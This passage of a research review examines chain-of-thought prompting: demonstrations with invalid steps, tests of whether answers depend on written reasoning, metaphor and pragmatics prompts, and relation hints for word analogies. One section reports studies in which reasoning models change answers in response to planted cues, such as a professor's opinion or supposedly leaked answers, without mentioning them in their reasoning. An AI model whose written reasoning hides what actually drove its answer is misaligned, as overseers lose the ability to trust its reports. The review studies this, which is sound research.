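Text-davinci-002 scored 48.5% with valid demonstrations, 39.5% with invalid ones and 15.4% without any steps. Invalid demonstrations therefore preserved 73% of the gain from writing steps. This is a better measure than the share of total performance retained, which was 81% for this model and which Wang and colleagues emphasise in reporting a range of 80 to 90%, because the model could answer some questions without steps. The 9-point drop is well beyond chance. Of the 196 questions that the model got right with only one of the two prompts, it got 134 right with valid demonstrations and 62 with invalid ones. Sound reasoning in the demonstrations therefore helped this model somewhat, though much less than one might expect.

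When the model reached the right answer after demonstrations with invalid logic, its own steps were almost always sound. Irrelevant demonstrations did more damage. When both the numbers and the wording were irrelevant, 15 of the 20 chains that the team inspected were no longer about the question, and many were about stock topics such as cats and dogs. (Part of this loss may instead come from the demonstrated answers, which random numbers also make wrong.) The pattern was similar on 125 questions that require combining facts, such as naming someone's grandchild. On a scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words, text-davinci-002 scored 45.2 with valid steps, 39.4 with invalid ones, 23.9 with irrelevant ones and 20.6 with no steps.

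Wang and colleagues conclude that these models had mostly learned to reason in training, and that demonstrations show them what form the output should take. The results for Flan-PaLM support this, since its developers had trained it on chains of thought for both kinds of task and no damage to the steps made any real difference. The conclusion may not extend to tasks a model hasn't learned. Wang and colleagues left out symbolic tasks such as joining last letters because their steps are too uniform to damage in these ways.

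Newer models seem to depend even less on demonstrated reasoning. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) added noise to the demonstrations for three Qwen2.5 models, and accuracy mostly held up. The largest model sometimes did slightly better with heavy noise than with none. But demonstrations can still do harm. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes reasoning models that copied steps from a demonstration because it shared words with the new question. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) used solved examples without reasoning steps, and changed how the inputs were expressed while keeping the answers correct. Accuracy on a sentiment test fell, in some cases below the score without demonstrations.

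A hint is an instruction rather than a demonstration, so these results don't carry over directly. But they suggest that a hint could improve the score even if its content were wrong, just by prompting the model to write steps about the problem. To show that the content helps, a researcher has to compare the hint with a wrong one on the same subject. An off-topic control isn't enough, because it can lower the score by leading the model away from the question. For the gear problem in the first section, the false relation "turns the same way as" is therefore a better control than a remark about what the gears are made of.

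### Whether the answer depends on the steps

A model could write sound steps and still arrive at its answer some other way. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested for this by editing the chains that a 175-billion-parameter model had written for eight multiple-choice tests. They cut a chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer. They also replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. In both cases, they recorded how often the answer changed.

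In one example, editing the steps clearly changed the model's answer. The question describes a population in which 30% own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the edited chain replaced 24% with 20%, the model calculated 6%. This wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

The table gives results for six of the tests. The second and third columns show roughly what share of answers changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the points where the team intervened.

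| Test | Chain cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing texts) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

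On the algebra test, the model relied heavily on its steps. On the easy science questions, it nearly always gave the same answer however the chain was changed. How much the model relied on the steps was only loosely related to how much they improved its accuracy. On LogiQA, the steps often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag they lowered it.

The earlier experiment with dots tried only short strings. Lanham and colleagues used strings up to the length of the longest chain sampled for a question and still found no gain. Rewording the chains barely changed accuracy, so the benefit doesn't depend on the exact phrasing.

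Larger models relied less on their steps. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did, probably because the larger model could more often reach the answer without one. Reasoning models can behave similarly. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of internal activity in which models reached an answer early and then kept writing out reasoning.

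### Cues that the chain of thought leaves out

Even when the answer depends on the written steps, the steps may not show what influenced them. To test this, researchers add a cue favoring one option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the professor. The papers call these cues hints, but unlike relation hints and process hints, they only give an answer.

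*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews earlier findings, including those of Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that features such as a supposed expert's opinion shifted models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of cue on two reasoning models. Young reports that when a cue changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

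Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and cues that always pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to that option 10,276 times with the five kinds of cue that add text. They acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer before in 35.5% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9%, and an answer supposedly obtained by unauthorised access in 79.4%.

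DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests three reasons: more explicit cues, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The same model scored 94.8% under a second scoring method. So the rate depends heavily on how it is measured, and 25% isn't typical of all reasoning models. But on Young's main measure, most models failed to mention the cue in a substantial share of cases.

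Models may be even less likely to mention hints that help them. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this pattern holds more widely, the absence of a helpful hint from a model's written reasoning is weak evidence that the model ignored it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain can omit a cue and still transmit its effect. They separated two routes from the cue to the answer:

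direct effect = E[p(x′, c) − p(x, c)]

indirect effect = E[p(x, c′) − p(x, c)]

Here p is the probability of the option that the cue points to, x is the question without the cue, and x′ is the question with it. The chains c and c′ are what the model wrote without and with the cue, and E is the average over questions. For the indirect effect, the model reads c′ but not the cue itself.

With the professor's opinion as the cue, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the selected chains didn't mention the professor. The steps were therefore more than an excuse added afterwards. But for Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the indirect effect was negative when the cue was hidden in metadata. The automated judge also detected only 31% of mentions of the cue, so some of the supposedly silent chains may have mentioned it. When Zaman and Srivastava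 repeated two of their other tests on chains without any of the cue's words, those findings didn't change.

### Benefiting from a hint without following it

A process hint might raise a model's score even if the model doesn't follow the recommended procedure, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the procedure helped. The hint might get the model to write more, keep it on the subject or give away part of the solution, and the model could then solve the problem in its own way. The model could also write out every stage of the procedure but reach the answer some other way, as the 175-billion-parameter model apparently did on easy science questions. Reading the text can show that a model skipped the procedure, but not that the procedure produced the answer.

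Editing the steps is a better test. In the gear problem, the process hint is to write down each gear's direction in turn. Suppose the model does this and correctly answers that the sixth gear turns counterclockwise. A researcher could then change the third gear from clockwise to counterclockwise and let the model continue from there. If the model derives each gear's direction from the previous one, it will write clockwise for the fourth gear, counterclockwise for the fifth and clockwise for the sixth, which is wrong. If it still answers counterclockwise, it has either corrected the mistake or reached the answer another way, such as by using the fact that six is even. Without such a test, a gain in accuracy can show that a process hint helps, but not that the model reasons the way the hint describes.

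## Metaphor prompts built from psychological theories

Psychologists have several theories of how people understand metaphors, and some are specific enough to turn into a process hint. Prystawski, Thibodeau and Goodman (2022), in *Psychologically-informed chain-of-thought prompts for metaphor understanding in large language models*, built prompts from two of these theories and tested them on GPT-3. Prystawski and Goodman also worked on the experiments with artificial worlds in the previous section. Understanding metaphors takes little calculation, so extra effective depth shouldn't matter much. But writing down a shared property might help the model connect two things that texts rarely compare. Few texts compare bagpipes to babies, for example, but many call one or the other loud.

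### From theory to rationale

According to a theory from the 1970s, readers first take a metaphor such as "A bagpipe is a newborn baby" literally, notice that it makes no sense, and only then look for a figurative meaning. Later experiments count against this for most metaphors. When people judge whether sentences are literally true, they take longer to reject a false one if it works as a metaphor. This suggests that the figurative meaning comes to mind without a deliberate search. Reaction times don't show what people infer from a metaphor, so Prystawski and colleagues turned to two theories about those inferences.

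According to one theory, a metaphor answers an unstated question about its subject, which linguists call the question under discussion. In a prompt based on this theory, the rationale (the reasoning text in a demonstration) begins with the question "How does a bagpipe sound?" The next steps are that the speaker answers by comparing a bagpipe to a newborn baby, and that newborn babies are loud. The chosen paraphrase is therefore "A bagpipe is loud."

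According to the other theory, understanding a metaphor means finding a property that two things share. The similarity rationale is shorter: a newborn baby is loud, a bagpipe is also loud, so the answer is that a bagpipe is loud. It doesn't explain why loudness was chosen over other properties the two might share, whereas a question about sound narrows the choice.

The researchers wrote these rationales only for the demonstrations. GPT-3 had to generate the question or the shared property for each new metaphor.

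### The test and its controls

The metaphors came from a 1988 collection that includes ratings of how familiar people find each one. The team kept 280, using 30 for demonstrations, 100 to tune the prompts and 150 for the final test. They wrote four paraphrases of each metaphor and scored them from 1 to 4. For a metaphor comparing a baby to a bagpipe, "loud" scores 4. "Delicate" scores 3 because it carries over a less fitting property, "a musical instrument" scores 2 because it is true of bagpipes but has nothing to do with babies, and "quiet" scores 1 because it is the opposite of "loud". Choosing at random would give an average score of 2.5.

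This scoring has weaknesses. A bagpipe is loud and is a musical instrument whether or not anyone compares it to a baby, so a model that ignored the metaphor and chose at random between these two true statements would average 3. Showing the model the paraphrases without the metaphor could measure this advantage. The researchers also relied on their own judgment to pick the best answers, and some of their choices are debatable. For "Craters are the moon's dimples", they gave the top score to the statement that craters give character to the moon's surface, not to the one that they are indentations.

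Every prompt contained the same ten metaphors as demonstrations. Besides the two theory-based prompts, there were three controls. The first gave only the answers. The second placed a true but unhelpful fact before each answer, such as that bagpipes originated in Scotland. The third identified the subject and object of the metaphor but didn't mention any property. The models were text-davinci-002 (DaVinci), which Kojima and colleagues also used, and the smaller text-curie-001 (Curie), which performs about as well as the GPT-3 version with 6.7 billion parameters.

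| Text before the answer | Curie: mean score | Curie: unreadable answers | DaVinci: mean score | DaVinci: unreadable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 4 | 3.71 | 0 |
| True but unhelpful fact | 2.55 | 22 | 3.58 | 1 |
| Subject and object only | 2.63 | 47 | 3.84 | 2 |
| Question under discussion | 2.76 | 2 | 3.74 | 2 |
| Similarity | 2.72 | 12 | 3.68 | 5 |

Curie scored at chance without rationales. The question rationales raised its score by 0.27, a difference just short of statistical significance. Curie scored significantly above chance with either kind of theory-based rationale, but this doesn't show that it did better than without rationales. The question rationales had a smaller advantage over the other controls, scoring 0.21 higher than the unhelpful facts and 0.13 higher than naming the subject and object.

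That last comparison is uncertain because some answers were excluded. A program looked for a letter after a fixed phrase such as "the speaker is saying", and the team excluded any response without one. With only the subject and object named, this rule excluded 47 of Curie's 150 answers, so its average of 2.63 covers the other 103. Giving every excluded answer the lowest score would lower that average to 2.12, but would lower the average for question rationales only to 2.74. The question rationales may have helped Curie more than the other added texts did partly because they kept more of its answers in a usable form.

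DaVinci's score could rise by at most 0.29. The question rationales raised it by 0.03, the similarity rationales lowered it by 0.03, and naming the subject and object raised it by 0.13. The question rationales also name both, so the question and the property apparently added no further benefit and may have cancelled some of it. Prystawski and colleagues suggest that DaVinci sometimes had trouble with the syntax of a metaphor, which naming its parts would help with. The unhelpful facts lowered the score, so adding true text about the subject isn't enough to raise it. But these differences are small, and only the best and worst prompts have 95% confidence intervals that don't overlap.

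In some of Curie's mistakes, the rationale contained a useful intermediate result that the model didn't use in its answer. For "Love is a flower", it wrote that a flower is beautiful but chose "Love is an emotion", even though another option was that love is beautiful. For "Memories are the roots that clutch", it wrote that roots hold the soil in place but chose "Memories are long" over "Memories are stabilizing."

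### Unfamiliar metaphors

Without rationales, DaVinci did better on metaphors that people had rated as more familiar, but this effect was no longer significant with rationales. Prystawski and colleagues propose that rationales may help the model reason about metaphors it can't recall from its training data, much as people seem to deliberate more over novel ones.

The evidence for this is weak. The effect of familiarity also lost significance with the unhelpful facts, which contain no reasoning about the metaphor. The estimated effect was 0.36 without rationales (95% interval 0.01 to 0.73) and 0.20 with question rationales (95% interval −0.14 to 0.55), which is easily compatible with no change. Without rationales, DaVinci scored 0.13 higher on the 30 most familiar metaphors than on the 30 least familiar, and this difference was 0.09 with question rationales.

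DaVinci did very well even on the less familiar metaphors, and the team called for a test with much more novel ones. *Towards Multimodal Metaphor Understanding* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) wrongly cites the study as showing that large models can do poorly on highly novel metaphors.

GPT-4 later interpreted novel metaphors without any theory in the prompt. In *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*, Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2023) asked it for one-sentence interpretations of 55 metaphors translated into English from Serbian poetry, such as "A cemetery is a sad theatre". Judges who didn't know an AI was involved gave GPT-4 a higher average score than any of the 39 students who did the same task. Both GPT-4 and the students did better on metaphors whose English wording had already appeared online. The study didn't test rationales, but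 its results suggest that a stronger model needs them less.

### Theories of conversation on newer models

Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, ran a larger test with better controls. Their prompts summarized a theory and told the model to reason in line with it, without demonstrations. One summary covered the philosopher Paul Grice's theory, in which listeners assume that a speaker is being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. If the literal meaning seems to break one of these rules, listeners look for another meaning. The other covered relevance theory, in which listeners look for the interpretation that gives them the most for the least effort.

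The test had 520 multiple-choice questions about implied meanings, 100 of them on metaphors. One metaphor question asks what Bob means when he calls investors "squirrels collecting nuts", and the answer is that they buy stocks hoping for future profit. The baseline prompt asked the model to think step by step. As a control, the team made up a theory that an expression means whatever most people take it to mean, and described it in a similar format. The table gives accuracy in percent.

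| Model | Metaphors: steps only | Metaphors: Grice | Metaphors: relevance theory | All questions: steps only | All questions: Grice | All questions: invented theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90 | 96 | 98 | 87.7 | 94.0 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79 | 83 | 84 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 62 | 58 | 59.2 | 65.6 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66 | 64 | 65 | 61.2 | 66.0 | 60.8 |
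| Qwen2.5 14B | 70 | 78 | 70 | 69.6 | 79.6 | 72.2 |
| phi-4 | 85 | 86 | 87 | 77.5 | 87.7 | 80.7 |

Across all the questions, the summary of Grice's theory added an average of 7.6 points to step-by-step prompting, while the invented theory added 1.1. This is good evidence that the hint's content mattered, not just its length or authoritative tone. The gains for metaphors were much smaller, averaging 2.8 points for Grice's theory and 1.7 for relevance theory. With 100 metaphors, most scores have a standard error of 3 to 5 points, though it is smaller for the highest scores. Most of the overall gain came from other kinds of question, especially irony, where Grice's theory added almost 14 points on average.

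The summary may also work simply by steering the model away from literal wrong options, rather than through the theory itself. Sato and colleagues selected question types that test non-literal meanings, and the Grice prompt tells the model to look beyond the literal meaning when something doesn't fit. A one-sentence warning that the speaker may not mean the words literally would be a useful control. When the prompt named a theory without explaining it, whether the theory was real made little difference. GPT-4o scored 90.2% when told to follow Grice's theory and 90.0% when told to follow an invented "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory".

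Other tests are harder to interpret. *Conceptual Metaphor Theory as a Prompting Paradigm for Large Language Models* (Kramer, 2025) tested a prompt based on the theory that people understand abstract things through concrete ones, as in "time is money". The prompt improved the ratings of four small models, but it also contained worked examples that the baseline lacked. The model that rated the answers could see which ones came from the theory prompt. Some criteria measured whether an answer matched the concrete and abstract domains, which the prompt had taught the models to do.

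Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another. Their "chain-of-thought" prompt explained the task more fully and included examples, but they limited answers to five tokens, so the models couldn't write any steps. On pairs with metaphors, Llama 3 8B still scored 81.5% with this prompt, up from 61.0% with a shorter prompt that also had examples. It gained almost as much on literal rewordings of the same sentences, from 60.0% to 79.6%, so the longer prompt mainly helped with the task rather than with metaphor.

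Researchers have also used theory-based prompts to detect metaphors instead of interpreting them, again with mixed results. *Metaphor identification using large language models* (2025) describes one earlier study in which a short explanation of conceptual metaphor theory did not help, and another, by Tian and colleagues, in which step-by-step guidance helped substantially.

### Which part of a theory helps

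Exaggerated prices illustrate the idea of an unstated question. If someone says that a kettle cost $10,000, listeners infer that it was expensive, not that it cost that much. A mathematical model of this inference combines the speaker's possible goals, such as stating the price or complaining about it, with what the listener knows about typical prices. Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, turned this model into a worked example about a toaster and tested it on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They measured how closely the language models' probabilities for different prices correlated with people's.

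The average correlation for the three models was 0.43 without the example and 0.58 with it. It was 0.51 with an example that covered only the speaker's goals and 0.69 with one that covered only typical prices. The goals example was closer to the question under discussion but helped less. The models' price estimates already had correlations of about 0.9 with people's expectations, but the models needed a prompt to apply them.

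This comparison isn't quite fair to the full theory, because in the printed prompts the full example estimates whether the buyer thinks the toaster is expensive, while the two partial examples estimate the probability of a particular price, as the test required. The plain prompt had no example, so some of the gain over it may come from including a solved case.

Newer models still take stated prices more literally than people do. In *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, Fred says that a new laptop cost $51. People gave that exact price a probability of about 19% and spread the rest over prices such as $500 and $1,000. GPT-5.2 gave $51 about 80% on average, and Gemini gave it 100% every time.

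## Naming the relation in word analogies

The word analogy "lens is to glass as sweater is to wool" depends on the relation "made of", so such analogies are a natural test for relation hints. In the metaphor experiments, GPT-3 had to find the shared property of each new metaphor by itself. In *KnowledgePrompts*, Wijesiriwardene, Wickramarachchi and colleagues (2025) instead stated the relation in the prompt and added a sentence about how to use it. They describe this method as an adaptation of chain-of-thought prompting. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo from 45.70% to 55.25%, but most of the other eight models hardly changed, and one got much worse.

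The SAT, an American college entrance exam, included word analogies until 2005, and Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a set of 374 such questions. In one, the task is to choose which of five pairs is related in the same way as "audacious" and "boldness", and the answer is "sanctimonious" and "hypocrisy". GPT-3 scored 53.7% without demonstrations and 65.2% with a few, compared with an average of 57% among college applicants.

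### Building the questions and prompts

Wijesiriwardene and colleagues assembled a larger and more varied test of 15,000 multiple-choice questions covering 236 relations. About 14,000 of these use word pairs from a collection that Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *ANALOGYKB*. The collection draws mainly on two knowledge graphs, ConceptNet for everyday knowledge and Wikidata for facts about the world. Knowledge graphs are databases that link concepts with labels such as "part of" or "author". Two pairs with the same label form an analogy. Annotators checked 200 such analogies from each graph and accepted at least 98% of them.

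To make a question, the team took one pair as the stem, a second pair with the same label as the correct answer, and pairs with other labels as the wrong options. The remaining 1,000 questions came from older tests that didn't state the relation, so two researchers identified it by hand. Nearly all the questions have five options, so random guessing would get about 20% right.

In the team's printed example, the stem is "lens" and "glass". The five numbered options pair a well with water, a saw with wood, a sweater with wool, fuel with fire, and ink with paper. The plain prompt asks for the analogous pair and tells the model to reply only with a number from 1 to 5. The right answer is 3, sweater and wool.

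Two further prompts put one or five solved questions before the new question. A program selected the ones most similar to it. For the lens question, the first solved question pairs "cloth" and "threads" with "chain" and "links".

Two other prompts add paths from knowledge graphs. For the stem and each option, a program looked for a series of links from one word to the other in ConceptNet, Wikidata and WordNet, a database of English word meanings. When ConceptNet or Wikidata had several paths, one prompt used a random path and the other used the path closest in meaning to the pair. In the printed example, one path for the stem reads "glass related to device, device is a camera, camera is a lens". The other goes from an optical device through containers to a glass, which is the wrong sense of the word. Neither path includes the fact that lenses are made of glass. The words "made of" appear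 in the path for sweater and wool ("coat made of wool"), but also in the path for saw and wood, which includes the claim that metal is made of saw.

The sixth prompt adds the hint to the plain prompt in two sentences. The first gives "made of" as the implicit relation between "lens" and "glass", and the second tells the model that the correct choice "should have the same implicit relation". The prompt thus combines a relation hint with a very short process hint. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues based it on how people usually solve these questions, which is to look at the first pair, identify its relation and choose the option that shares it. The hint makes the first two steps unnecessary, because a solver could ignore the first pair and look for one in which the first thing is made of the second.

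### Results for nine models

The table gives accuracy in percent. The graph column is for the version that used the closest path, and the last column compares the hinted prompt with the plain one.

| Model | Plain | One example | Graph paths | Relation hint | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45.70 | 31.79 | 38.79 | 55.25 | +9.55 |
| Flan-T5 | 36.47 | 40.09 | 14.62 | 44.26 | +7.79 |
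| Zephyr | 29.46 | 34.05 | 17.22 | 15.83 | −13.63 |
| Mistral | 26.59 | 26.22 | 24.42 | 27.37 | +0.78 |
| Orca | 24.54 | 23.28 | 18.81 | 24.20 | −0.34 |
| Falcon | 24.17 | 23.21 | 25.01 | 25.40 | +1.23 |
| GPT-2 | 22.65 | 22.49 | 6.17 | 21.64 | −1.01 |
| CodeT5 | 20.64 | 24.33 | 17.47 | 21.64 | +1.00 |
| CodeParrot | 0.00 | 10.11 | 0.01 | 2.09 | +2.09 |
| Mean | 25.58 | 26.17 | 18.06 | 26.41 | +0.83 |

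Wijesiriwardene and colleagues report a relative gain of about 21% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, or 9.55 points. With 15,000 questions, the standard error of each score is at most 0.4 points, so neither this gain nor Flan-T5's is due to chance. But Zephyr lost more than either of them gained, and the mean over the nine models rose by less than one point.

Even that small rise may come from a misprint. The team's table gives CodeParrot 0% with the plain prompt and 12.60% with five examples, but their text and one of their charts match the table only if these two figures are swapped. In that case, the mean for the plain prompt is 26.98%, and the hint lowered it slightly.

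The hint's effect also varied between models, which the mean doesn't show. Five of them scored between 20% and 27% with the plain prompt, not far above chance, and a hint can't do much for a model that is close to guessing. The two models with the highest plain scores gained the most. Zephyr had the third-highest plain score, but its hinted score of 15.83% is below what random guessing would produce. The scoring required an exact match, so perhaps Zephyr responded to the extra sentences with explanations that the program couldn't read. The team doesn't say how many answers were unreadable, so it's hard to tell whether the hint worsened Zephyr's choices or only their format.

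Adding knowledge from the graphs made most models worse. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 38.29% with random paths and 38.79% with the closest ones. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues conclude that relevant knowledge doesn't always help, though the paths for "lens" and "glass" suggest that much of it wasn't relevant. The fall was concentrated in the 2,995 questions for which all three graphs had paths, where GPT-3.5-Turbo scored only 7.20%, far below the 20% expected by chance. If this and the overall score come from the same run, the model got about 47% of the remaining questions right, slightly more than its plain score on the full test. The questions with three paths may be harder, but difficulty alone wouldn't push a score below chance. Either the paths steered the model towards particular wrong options, or it often gave answers in the wrong form.

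Solved examples also hurt GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored 31.79% with one example and 41.21% with five. But they helped when Yuan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to supply the last word of 100 SAT analogies. The share of acceptable answers rose from 78% to 91% when the prompt included eight similar analogies from the researchers' collection.

### What the comparison leaves open

*KnowledgePrompts* used only prompts that required a bare number as the answer, so none of them asked for a chain of thought. GPT-3.5-Turbo was supposed to answer directly with and without the hint, so written steps are an unlikely explanation for its 9.55-point gain with the hint. The hinted prompt was longer than the plain one, averaging 176 tokens against 110, but length is also an unlikely explanation because the prompts with graph paths or one example had over 270 tokens and lowered this model's score.

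The experiment can't show that the hint is better than asking for steps, because the team didn't test "Let's think step by step". With that prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo might have written "a lens is made of glass" without the hint and improved just as much.

It is also unclear which of the two added sentences helped. Testing one prompt with only the relation and another with only the advice to look for the same relation would have separated their effects. Testing a false relation, such as "used for", would have shown whether the model uses the content of the hint. The researchers used a single template for each prompt and list this among their limitations. In the experiments by Kojima and colleagues, results on the same problems differed by as much as 33 points between helpful opening phrases, so a gain of 10 points from one wording needs to be checked with other wordings.

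The hint may also be more informative than it looks, because for most questions it is the label that the researchers used to pick the correct option. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues call such hints the most expensive kind of knowledge they tested and impractical to produce by hand on a large scale.

### Finding a relation and applying it

*Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors* (Kang, Wu and Lu, 2026) divides solving an analogy into two steps, as the psychologist Charles Spearman did a century ago. The solver first extracts the relation from one pair and then transfers it to another. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) points out that a third step, searching memory for a suitable match, is unnecessary when the question lists the options. So when a multiple-choice prompt also names the relation, the model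 only has to check which option fits.

GPT-3.5-Turbo still got 45% of these questions wrong. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues report the scores with hints separately for each of the five most common relations, which make up a fifth of the test. The table shows these scores for the two best models.

| Relation named in the prompt | Questions | GPT-3.5-Turbo (%) | Flan-T5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| part of | 1,030 | 27.18 | 25.05 |
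| is a | 702 | 31.34 | 29.20 |
| at location | 518 | 32.24 | 31.85 |
| follows | 376 | 35.11 | 28.46 |
| producer | 374 | 53.21 | 37.97 |

For "part of", both models scored only a little above chance, even with the relation named in the prompt. Across all five relations, GPT-3.5-Turbo got about 33% right, which implies about 61% on the rest of the test. The team doesn't report scores by relation without the hint, so we don't know which relations it helped with.

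The scores may be low because these labels are vague. "Part of" could describe a wheel and a car, a player and a team, or a province and a country. The graphs are also incomplete, so an option marked wrong may also fit the named relation but lack its label. The annotators for Yuan and colleagues' collection checked whether the matching pairs really matched, but not whether the other pairs failed to match.

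Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied the two parts more directly, using three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A typical item was "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", which the model had to complete with "George Orwell". They kept an analogy only if the model could also complete "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is". They dropped it if the model could solve it without the first pair, since the title "1984" alone might suggest Orwell. So in every failure they studied, the model gave the right answer when the prompt stated the relation. This is good evidence that naming a relation can correct a failed analogy, but because the analogies were selected this way, the study can't show how often it does.

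Lee and colleagues then looked for the cause of these failures. For three relations, they replaced the first pair in a failed analogy with one that had worked in another analogy with the same relation. If the model's only problem was extracting the relation, this easier pair should have solved it. The replacement fixed between 32.3% and 38.4% of the failures, depending on the model. For the remaining failures, they copied the model's internal representation of the second term, such as "Jane Austen", to the position of the word "as", which links the two pairs. This fixed another 25.9% to 38.1%.

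They conclude that these models often have trouble applying a relation, whereas people mostly have trouble finding it. The first experiment doesn't fully separate the two problems, because a model may not find the relation every time from a pair that worked once. The second figure is a best case, since the team reported the combination of layers that gave the largest gain. But the results fit the low scores for "part of", where finding the relation wasn't the problem.

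A relation hint can be given as a vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activations, instead of in words. Kang and colleagues made vectors for 118 basic relations. For each new analogy, they estimated how well each relation fitted the first pair, combined the vectors accordingly, and added the result while the model completed the second pair. The model's own probabilities determine how the vectors are combined, so nobody has to name the relation. They report marked improvements on difficult analogies, including the SAT set. Without the added vector, Llama 3.1 8B had the right word among its five most probable answers for 52.7% of the SAT questions.

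### When several answers fit

Many word pairs have more than one relation, so naming a single one may not be enough. In *From Prototypical to Relational*, Das and Balke (2025) wrote 1,210 four-option questions in which every option shares at least one relation with the stem. In one, the stem is Washington and the United States, and the options pair the capitals of South Korea, Comoros, Saint Vincent and Canada with their countries.

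They defined the correct answer in three ways, and the one called relational overlap is the most relevant to relation hints. GPT-4.1 listed the relations in each pair from sentences in Wikipedia, and the researchers removed duplicates and doubtful entries. GPT-4.1 then repeatedly picked the most and least important relation from small groups. The importance of a relation r for a pair is

S(r) = P(most important) − P(least important) + φ

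where φ is a constant greater than 1 that keeps the result positive. To compare a stem a with an option b, Das and Balke multiplied the two importance scores of each shared relation and added up the products:

overlap(a, b) = Σ Sₐ(r) · S_b(r)

In an example with invented scores, the stem is London and England, which has 2.2 for "capital of" and 1.5 for "largest city in". The correct answer, Seoul and South Korea, has 2.3 and 1.6, so its overlap with the stem is 2.2 × 2.3 + 1.5 × 1.6 = 7.46. Ottawa is the capital of Canada but not its largest city, so even with 2.4 for "capital of", its overlap is only 2.2 × 2.4 = 5.28.

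Das and Balke tested 15 models with a plain prompt, a request to think step by step, and a hint. The hint listed the stem's relations and their importance scores, with instructions to find and score each option's relations, multiply the scores and add the products. It was therefore both a relation hint and a detailed process hint. The table shows percentage accuracy on relational overlap for six of the models and the average for all 15.

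| Model | Plain | Step by step | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 22.13 | 28.36 | 31.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.44 | 27.62 | 36.06 |
| Llama 3 70B | 29.03 | 28.12 | 25.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.16 | 21.33 | 25.55 |
| GPT-4o | 27.95 | 28.68 | 30.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.61 | 29.19 | 30.93 |
| Mean of 15 models | 19.29 | 21.15 | 24.37 |

This experiment includes the step-by-step baseline that *KnowledgePrompts* lacks, so the hint's effect can be separated from the effect of asking for steps. Llama 2 70B gained 9 points with the hint, but asking for steps alone produced 6.2 of them. GPT-4.1 gained 1.3 points over the plain prompt, about the size of the standard error. Llama 3 70B did worse with the hint than with either of the other prompts. On average, the prompt with the hint scored 5.1 points higher than the plain prompt and 3.2 points higher than the step-by-step prompt.

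Chance is 25%, so even with the hint, the average model did no better than guessing. Phi, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, rose from 7.11% to 15.31%, which is closer to chance. Such low scores without the hint suggest that some models tended to choose a different kind of answer, such as the best-known pair, or gave unreadable answers.

A low score with the plain prompt isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning either, because all four options are defensible and the prompt didn't tell the models which definition of "correct" would apply. The hint did, so some of its benefit may come from explaining the scoring rule. This makes it more surprising that GPT-4.1 chose the matching option only 30.93% of the time with the hint, which gave it the stem's rankings and the formula. GPT-4.1 had also ranked the relations that defined the correct answers. Das and Balke found that its rankings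 agreed well with those of seven experts (0.79, compared with 0.56 for crowd workers), but they checked only 12 pairs of countries and capitals, so the rankings may not be very reliable outside that area.

Under a second definition, the correct answer was the most typical example of the relation. The process hint was to identify the relation and choose the option that best represents it, but the hint did not name the relation. Average accuracy across the 15 models was 37.4% with the plain prompt, 37.4% with a request for step-by-step reasoning and 39.6% with the hint. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each scored about 2 points lower with the hint than with the plain prompt.

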